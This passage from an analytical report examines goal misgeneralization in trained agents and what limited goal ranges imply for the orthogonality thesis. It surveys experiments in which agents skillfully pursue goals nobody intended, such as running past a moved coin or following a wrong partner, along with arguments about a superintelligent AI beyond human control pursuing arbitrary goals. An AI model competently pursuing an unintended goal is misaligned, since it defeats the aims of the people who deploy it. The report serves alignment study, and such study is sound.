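| Singh's planner, goals 100 steps away | New cost function with the world model frozen | Diagnosed as a bad measure of distance |
| π0.5 after an instruction swap | New instruction in an unchanged scene | Partly diagnosed: the policy often picks the wrong object, but nobody knows why |
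| GOAT on the untrained half of a table | Near-mirror-image tasks | Measured; missing data probably matter, but the faulty part is unknown |
| Entity-centric policies with extra cubes | Success per cube | Measured; no comparison with a policy trained on six cubes |

*Bilinear Flow Policy* only partly explains why its ordinary policy failed. Physical difficulty can't be the main cause, and the policy often failed even when given exact positions, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation. But the results don't show whether it encoded the goal wrongly, lacked a movement it needed or drifted into unfamiliar states. Supplying hand-made encodings or retraining one part at a time would help separate these causes.

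### Competent pursuit of something else

The most complete evidence that agents can competently pursue the wrong goal comes from simple games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies but usually ran past the coin to the end. They called this goal misgeneralization and contrasted it with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

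One proposed formal method for telling missing skills from misread goals compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal, whether or not that goal was the intended one, with how probable the path would be if the agent were following a rule with no goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behavior for an agent that went to the goal's old position, and about 7% for an agent that got stuck after starting from a new square. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

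The value network would have been a misleading guide to what the policy pursued. It gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not the coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The policy had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both missing skills and a misread goal. It had learned to visit colored spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it lacked the skills to cope and got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully pursued the wrong goal, following the partner and collecting penalties.

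Their definition resembles the retraining test. An agent is capable of a task if it can be tuned to perform the task well with much less training than learning it from scratch would take. A failure is goal misgeneralization if the agent is capable of the intended task but its behavior fits another goal. The invented arm meets both conditions, since 40 demonstrations repair its performance and until then it reliably pushes red blocks to the right. A misread goal can therefore also be a case of goal misgeneralization.

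Varying the goal can still help show whether an agent misreads the goal or ignores it. If the photograph shows the red block at −10 and then at −25, the hypothetical arm pushes it to 10 and then to 25. The destination changes with the photograph, so the arm is using the goal but encoding it wrongly. An arm that ignored the photograph would push the block to the same place both times. Researchers can run the same test on robots that follow language instructions by swapping the instruction.

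### Preferences formed in training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether one can predict which goal an agent will pursue. They trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes. Twelve learned to reach a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 then trained on a second object. Each of the 276 test environments had a maze with two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first in each of 100 attempts. Some objects had a color or shape absent from training.

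They gave every object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings, so that a larger difference in score meant a stronger preference. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the object pairs. For 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes were therefore mostly consistent, though nothing in training had required this.

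Shape usually influenced the choices more than color, and preferences from the first stage often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a score and an object's value is the sum of its features' scores. In an idealized version of the model, each training stage changes the scores by the smallest amount that brings the goal's value to a fixed level.

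Suppose training brings a goal's total score up to 4, all scores start at zero, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" 2 points each. A red ring is now worth 2, so training on it next adds only 2 points, one each to "red" and "ring". The scores are then 3 for "red", 2 for "cross" and 1 for "ring". The red cross is worth 5 and the red ring 4, so the model predicts a preference for the earlier goal. Training on the red ring alone would have given "ring" 2 points, so the existing score for "red" reduced how much was learned about the new shape.

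The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and training on one feature to affect another. It has 57 parameters shared across 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects, and it fitted the data better than the alternatives. When fitted to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences.

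Neither these agents nor the coin-collecting agent received a goal as an input. Training fixed what they pursued, so they had no given goal to encode wrongly. The results show that consistent preferences can arise outside the training range, but they do not show how often a goal-conditioned agent replaces its given goal with another. Brown and Young also used only one network design in one kind of maze, with one training run per sequence of goals.

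### Whether skill and goal encoding are separate parts

The diagnostic tests assume that skill and goal encoding can be changed separately. The hypothetical robot has a separate network for each, but a real policy may be a single network in which no one layer contains the goal.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence for separate parts. It studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese, which was always near the top right corner during training. At one layer, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese's position. Replacing the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's preferred move at a fork in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the move in 11% of cases.

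Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations by hand often sent the agent to a chosen place. The researchers did not retrain the network, so it must have used its existing navigation skill to reach a new target.

Representing a goal and acting on it may also require different information. *Dual Goal Representations* tested a policy derived directly from the value function that produced the goal vectors, and on five of six tasks it did worse than a separately trained policy. The paper explains that an ant's position in the maze may be enough to describe its goal, but controlling its legs requires all the joint angles.

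The same studies also contain evidence against a clean separation between missing skills and misread goals. Mini and colleagues could only partly redirect the agent by editing its network. The average probability per step of following the direct path to a chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have carried the goal. Redirection worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the top right corner, so how well an edit worked depended on where the agent was used to going.

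The zero scores on the image puzzles also suggest that a policy may work well without forming a goal encoding that engineers could replace or retrain on its own. A standard policy, which receives the current image and the goal image stacked together, solved 22% of the smaller puzzle and 65% of the larger one. When Park and colleagues made the same method encode the two images separately before combining them, it solved neither. In Lights Out, the useful information is which lights differ between the current board and the goal, and an encoder that receives only the goal can't calculate this. Hong and colleagues' partial success in retraining only the goal-dependent half of a value network also suggests incomplete separation.

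Even a system with explicitly separate modules can have failures that involve both skills and goals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that propose targets for themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them. Rejecting a bad target is part of choosing a goal, and it relies on an estimate that depends on the agent's own abilities.

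*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a planner with one model of how the world changes and another of how desirable the results are. If the second model is biased, improving the first can make the planner pursue the wrong goal more competently. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to test whether skill and goal are separable instead of assuming it. They can keep the controller fixed, give it the vectors for many other goals from many starting states, and count how often its behavior follows the new vector. A high rate would justify repairing the goal encoding separately, while a low rate would mean that skill and goal have to be retrained together.

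## What a limited goal range means for the orthogonality thesis

If engineers can give a robot a new goal without harming its skills, then its goals and skills are separate. The orthogonality thesis is a similar claim about intelligent agents in general. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to argue that a very intelligent machine would not automatically have goals that people approve of. A network that can reach thousands of goals looks like an example of the thesis, so its failures on other goals might seem to be evidence against it.

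### Weak and strong versions

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the orthogonality thesis its standard form, which is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, so a brilliant planner could have counting grains of sand as its only goal. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

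In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that are too complex to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He leaves open whether one agent's goals and intelligence can change independently over time.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form holds that for any goal, an agent that pursues it could exist, as long as it isn't too hard to compute how to reach the goal. The strong form adds that the agent doesn't have to be more complicated or less efficient than the goal itself requires. To make this plausible, he imagines aliens who pay people a fortune for every paperclip. People could work out how to make many paperclips, so an agent that wanted paperclips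 for their own sake could make at least as many.

None of these versions implies anything about which goals training tends to produce. A combination of traits can be possible but unlikely, such as a very tall person with tiny feet. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that the usual arguments show only that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is logically and physically possible, and that "orthogonality" is a poor name for so weak a claim. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. But he also writes that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values, and that claim about difficulty needs its own evidence.

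### The constructive argument

One way to support the thesis is to describe how to build the agents. Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky each supply parts of this argument, and the numbered version is reconstructed here:

1. An agent can choose what to do by predicting the outcomes of possible plans and carrying out the plan whose outcome scores highest on a separate objective.
2. How well the agent predicts and searches does not depend on the objective.
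3. A programmer can replace the objective with any other that the agent can compute from predicted outcomes.
4. The same skill at prediction and search can therefore serve any such objective.
5. This is true of planners at every level of skill, so any level of intelligence can go with any such goal.

Suppose a planner predicts that three different pushes would leave a block at −10, 5 and 20 centimetres. It can use these same predictions for different objectives, picking the third push to get the block close to 18 centimetres or the first to get it as far left as possible.

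Armstrong considers the thesis trivially true of agents that maximize a score supplied by a programmer, because the programmer could supply another score. However, he points out that neural networks and humans don't work this way, so he gives further arguments that cover them. One involves an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level agent with any goal could ask the Oracle what each of its options would lead to and then pick the one that best serves its goal. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with that goal, so anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that people could build an Oracle.

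Goal-conditioned policies seem to extend the constructive argument to neural networks. Fixing a policy's goal input at one target produces an agent that always pursues that target. A policy that works for a thousand targets therefore yields a thousand agents with the same weights but different goals. Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky don't use goal-conditioned policies this way, so this step is also a reconstruction.

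Armstrong's informal test for having a goal is whether an agent brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points. A good policy with its input fixed passes this test for the chosen target. This is a reply to the possible objection that the network has only one final goal, which is to reach whatever target it receives.

### The objection from limited range

Suppose the policy reaches every target on the right half of a table and none on the left. The targets on the left are just as easy to describe, the arm can reach them, and blocks slide the same way there. If the network had a general pushing skill that it could apply to any target, it should succeed on the left too. Its failure suggests that premise 2 is false for this network. It may instead have learned many pairs of a goal and the behavior that reaches it.

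A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 is correct within that range but has no entry for 13 × 13. A calculator can find the answer because it contains a procedure for multiplying. If trained networks are like the table, the thousand agents above are weak evidence for the orthogonality thesis. A thousand separately trained networks would show just as well that training can produce competence at each of those goals, and neither group would give any reason to expect competence at a goal outside the training range. The objection matters beyond robotics if the most capable AI systems also get their abilities from training, since their goals and abilities would then develop together.

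The closest published version of this objection is in *Orthogonality is expensive*. The post distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that people can build an agent for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that one agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. According to the post, planning algorithms that have a world model separate goals cleanly from intelligence, but full generality requires too many resources to be the normal case.

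*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* helps explain why so much compute is needed. A system can work out each new problem directly, or it can train a network on many solved problems and let the network generalize from their solutions. Training the network takes a lot of compute, but each answer after that takes little. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of that post, places reinforcement learning without a world model under the trained-network approach, where most goal-conditioned policies belong.

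Unlike a multiplication table, networks often reach new goals that lie among their training goals, so they have learned more than a list. Outside the training range, their success rate often falls but stays above zero, and the size of the drop depends on the method. In *Bilinear Flow Policy*, the best method reached far more new goals than an ordinary policy trained on the same demonstrations, so the ordinary policy's limited range came mainly from how it learned.

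### Possible agents and trained agents

Yudkowsky would answer that the thesis requires only that at least one possible agent design could pursue each goal. His example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that maximizes a function of its own sensory data. It would be hard to make this agent care about creating diamonds in the world, but he doesn't count that as a counterexample because another design might have that goal.

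If the arm that fails on the left and its table are perfectly symmetric, a program can adapt the right-hand policy to left-hand targets. The program reflects the positions of the arm, block and target, passes them to the policy, and reflects the resulting action back. The new agent is as good at left-hand targets as the old one was at right-hand targets, so the old policy's failure doesn't show that its level of skill is incompatible with left-hand goals. The example also fits the strong form of the thesis, because the program adds only a few lines of code, but the same method works only for goals that a symmetry connects.

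Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must claim that, for some goal, no course of reinforcement learning could produce a highly capable agent that pursues it. They must also claim that a human society that badly wanted such an agent would fail to design one, even with a million years and huge resources. Both claims are far stronger than the claim that a particular network fails, and failures to push a block left are not evidence for either.

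If the orthogonality thesis covers all possible agent designs, the successes of trained policies give it little support. A robot that can put a mug anywhere on a table shows that modest skill is compatible with having each of those positions as a goal. It gives little information about superintelligent agents or completely different kinds of goals.

Armstrong's argument that such agents exist in principle uses AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run and that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* objects that AIXI can perform arbitrarily well or badly depending on the choice of its universal Turing machine, the abstract computer that interprets its programs. This is a good reason not to treat AIXI as a neutral standard of intelligence, but it doesn't show that replacing the goal would lower AIXI's performance if the machine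 stayed the same.

### Whether planners avoid the objection

A planner with an explicit cost function is a clearer example of the orthogonality thesis than a goal-conditioned policy, because a programmer can change the cost function without retraining the predictor, as Sobal and colleagues did.

Even so, premise 2 is not automatically true of a planner whose world model comes from data. The search procedure doesn't change with the objective, but the accuracy of the predictions may, because different goals lead the agent into different situations. In AnyGoal, planning with world models trained only on expert behavior often worked much worse for other goals. These models had never learned to predict accurately in the situations that the new goals required. This differs from the case Armstrong thinks would be strange, in which an agent predicts well while it has certain goals and loses this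 ability when its goals change.

Under this explanation, the range is limited because the agent lacks knowledge. An agent that doesn't know what happens when it pushes a block left will do badly at every goal that requires such a push. More varied data can supply the missing knowledge, and the agent can then use the same world model for old and new goals.

A commenter on Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" cites MuZero, a game-playing program, as a system built from learned networks that still searches for good actions. A trained system can therefore also use explicit search. But MuZero's model learns to predict only rewards, values and promising moves for the game it is playing, so a programmer couldn't simply replace its objective with one that depends on something else. A planner's objective can be replaced only if its model predicts whatever the new objective depends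 on.

### What retraining concedes

Another reply to the objection is that training on a new goal can restore an agent's competence. Fang and colleagues greatly improved π0.5's results on alternative tasks with two demonstrations of each. If the robot's skills had been usable only for the original tasks, so few examples should not have helped so much.

Critics can answer that this concedes their main point. If changing the goal requires changing the weights, the network had no empty slot for a goal. Retraining may also have added new pairs of goals and behaviors instead of redirecting an existing skill. This reply succeeds against premise 3 as a description of such networks, because they lack orthogonality at runtime. It doesn't refute Bostrom's or Armstrong's thesis, since both require only that an agent with the new goal can exist, and retraining can produce one.

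The amount of retraining an agent needs can help determine how much skill the old and new goals share. Suppose an untrained arm needs 10,000 demonstrations to learn to push to the left. If an arm that can already push to the right needs only 100, most of what it learned on the right is useful on the left. If the trained arm also needs 10,000, the two skills have almost nothing in common, and it makes sense to describe the network as storing separate pairs. This comparison is the report's own, but it is close to Shah and colleagues' definition of capability.

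### Missing skills and misread goals

Defenders of the thesis can also say that an arm unable to push left is simply less capable. It may still have the goal of moving the block left and fail to achieve it. Armstrong allows that an agent can have an impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic. On this view, a missing skill limits what an agent achieves but is not evidence about which goals it can have.

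This reply can make the thesis impossible to test. If we define intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals, every failure on a new goal counts as a lack of intelligence, and no experiment could show that skill depends on the goal. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the skill separately, for example by giving the arm familiar waypoints.

If the arm has the skill but misreads the goal, it may reliably push a block to the wrong side. This failure can be consistent with orthogonality in design, because the arm competently pursues a goal that nobody gave it. But it can also count against orthogonality at runtime, because the goal input doesn't fully determine what the arm pursues, so engineers can't choose its goal just by changing that input.

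### What broadly competent agents must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can use this result to argue that broad competence can't consist of unrelated pairs of goals and behaviors.

The theorem is about goal-conditioned policies in an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can reach any state from any other and the rules never change. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

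The proof recovers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how often a certain push moves a block. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Begin by moving left, then make the push ten times, with at most *k* successes.
- Begin by moving right, then make the push ten times, with more than *k* successes.

If the push works 70% of the time, the chance of more than six successes is 65% and the chance of more than seven is 38%. An optimal agent therefore begins by moving right when *k* is 6 and left when *k* is 7. We can estimate the push's success rate from this switch without looking inside the network.

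Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another. The error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 when *n* is 50 and 0.024 when *n* is 1,000. The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals that concern only the next step, even if we can infer nothing about the probabilities from its choices.

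This supports the constructive argument for networks that have no visible planner. Engineers could in principle extract the world model from such a policy, connect it to an ordinary planner and give the planner a new objective. Richens and colleagues conclude that learning certain sets of simple tasks gives an agent enough knowledge, in principle, to generalize to any task. They don't discuss the orthogonality thesis, and the connection to it is this report's inference.

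Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that sometimes choose at random and to environments the agent can only partly observe, and also showed that competence at simpler goals is enough. In the example above, "at most six successes" covers 848 different orders of success and failure, whereas the new proof needs only goals that offer a choice between two sequences.

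However, an agent with a limited goal range may not meet the theorem's conditions. The proof determines what a push on the left half of the table does by using goals that require the agent to make that push many times. If an arm fails at all such goals, the theorem guarantees nothing about its knowledge of the left half, even if its choices reveal a great deal about the right half.

An agent can fail at some goals and still have a good world model. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals of every depth tested. The researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities from these agents with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. But the training data came from random movement and didn't deliberately leave out a region, so the experiment doesn't show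 what an agent knows about a place it has never been.

Richens and colleagues also point out that their theorem proves that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A network could contain all the information needed for a left-hand push and still respond badly to a left-hand goal. Someone would have to extract that knowledge and build a planner around it before it could be reused. The theorem also doesn't cover where final goals come from, because every goal in it is an input.

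### Critics and intermediate positions

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. They dispute the argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity because it would be beyond human control and could have any goal. They think an AI would need general intelligence to be beyond human control, and that general intelligence includes the ability to consider whether a task is worth doing. A superintelligent Go program that could consider bribing its opponent should also be able to consider whether winning at Go matters. They see no reason to expect the thesis to hold for a system that can revise its goals in this way.

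Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an agent has to use some standard when it reflects on its goals. An agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips would ask whether switching to another goal would lead to more paperclips, and usually the answer would be no. It might agree to switch if a more powerful agent promised it a huge number of paperclips in return, but it would still judge the offer by its original goal. Häggström leaves open whether objective moral facts could change this.

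Experiments with limited goal ranges do little to settle this dispute. A goal-conditioned agent that succeeds at many goals displays the instrumental intelligence for which Müller and Cannon already accept the thesis. Its failures at new goals don't come from considering those goals and rejecting them. Its input format also limits it to one kind of goal, such as positions on a table, so it can't think beyond its task in the way Müller and Cannon imagine.

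Jessica Taylor (2024) argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, so the two are not fully independent, but that it does not lead all highly intelligent agents to the same values. One reason is that an agent's concepts change as it learns, and a goal stated in the old concepts may have no exact equivalent in the new ones. Engineers face a small version of this problem when they retrain a goal encoder, because goal vectors saved from the old encoder may no longer refer to the same places.

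Taylor interprets the strong form of the thesis as a claim about the length of the program needed to specify an agent:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant.

A new target inside the training range of an ordinary goal-conditioned network adds only two coordinates. A target outside it may also add all the changes that retraining makes to the weights, so this network doesn't satisfy the formula. But that doesn't refute the strong form, since a shorter program, like the one that reflects the table, may do the same job.

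Taylor also argues that we often can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by observing its behavior. Suppose an agent considers two situations equally likely. One action is worth 10 in the first situation and nothing in the second, and another is worth nothing in the first and 8 in the second. Their expected values are 5 and 4, so the agent picks the first action. A second agent considers the first situation twice as likely as the second but values every outcome there half as much as the first agent does. Its expected values are about 3.3 and 2.7, which have the same ratio, so it makes the same choice. The two agents always act alike, although they differ in both beliefs and values.

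Two descriptions also fit the behavior of the robot that pushes red blocks to the wrong side. We can say that it wants to reach the target in the photograph but has a false belief about where that is, or that it correctly pursues a different target. Tests that change the goal encoding can show which part of the network to repair, but they may not show which description is right.

Taylor considers this argument weaker than some of the others and presents the whole case as intuitive rather than as a mathematical proof. Research on trained policies supports the narrower point that goals and skills don't always occupy separate parts of a network. It offers much less support for the claim that values shift as intelligence grows. To test that claim, researchers would have to make agents more capable and measure whether their final goals change. Most of the experiments on goal range instead measured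 how well agents reached the goals they were given.

Yudkowsky also mentions a possibility that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, takes seriously but doesn't consider the most likely. Powerful AI systems with limited computing resources might be able to keep only some goals stable when they reflect on themselves. For example, their internal retraining might be able to check only goals defined directly by sensory data. Agents with other goals could then be possible in principle but very hard to produce by training. We can't tell whether this is so from a robot's failure to reach an unfamiliar target, because a system could be excellent at pursuing a commanded goal and still not keep it as a final goal.
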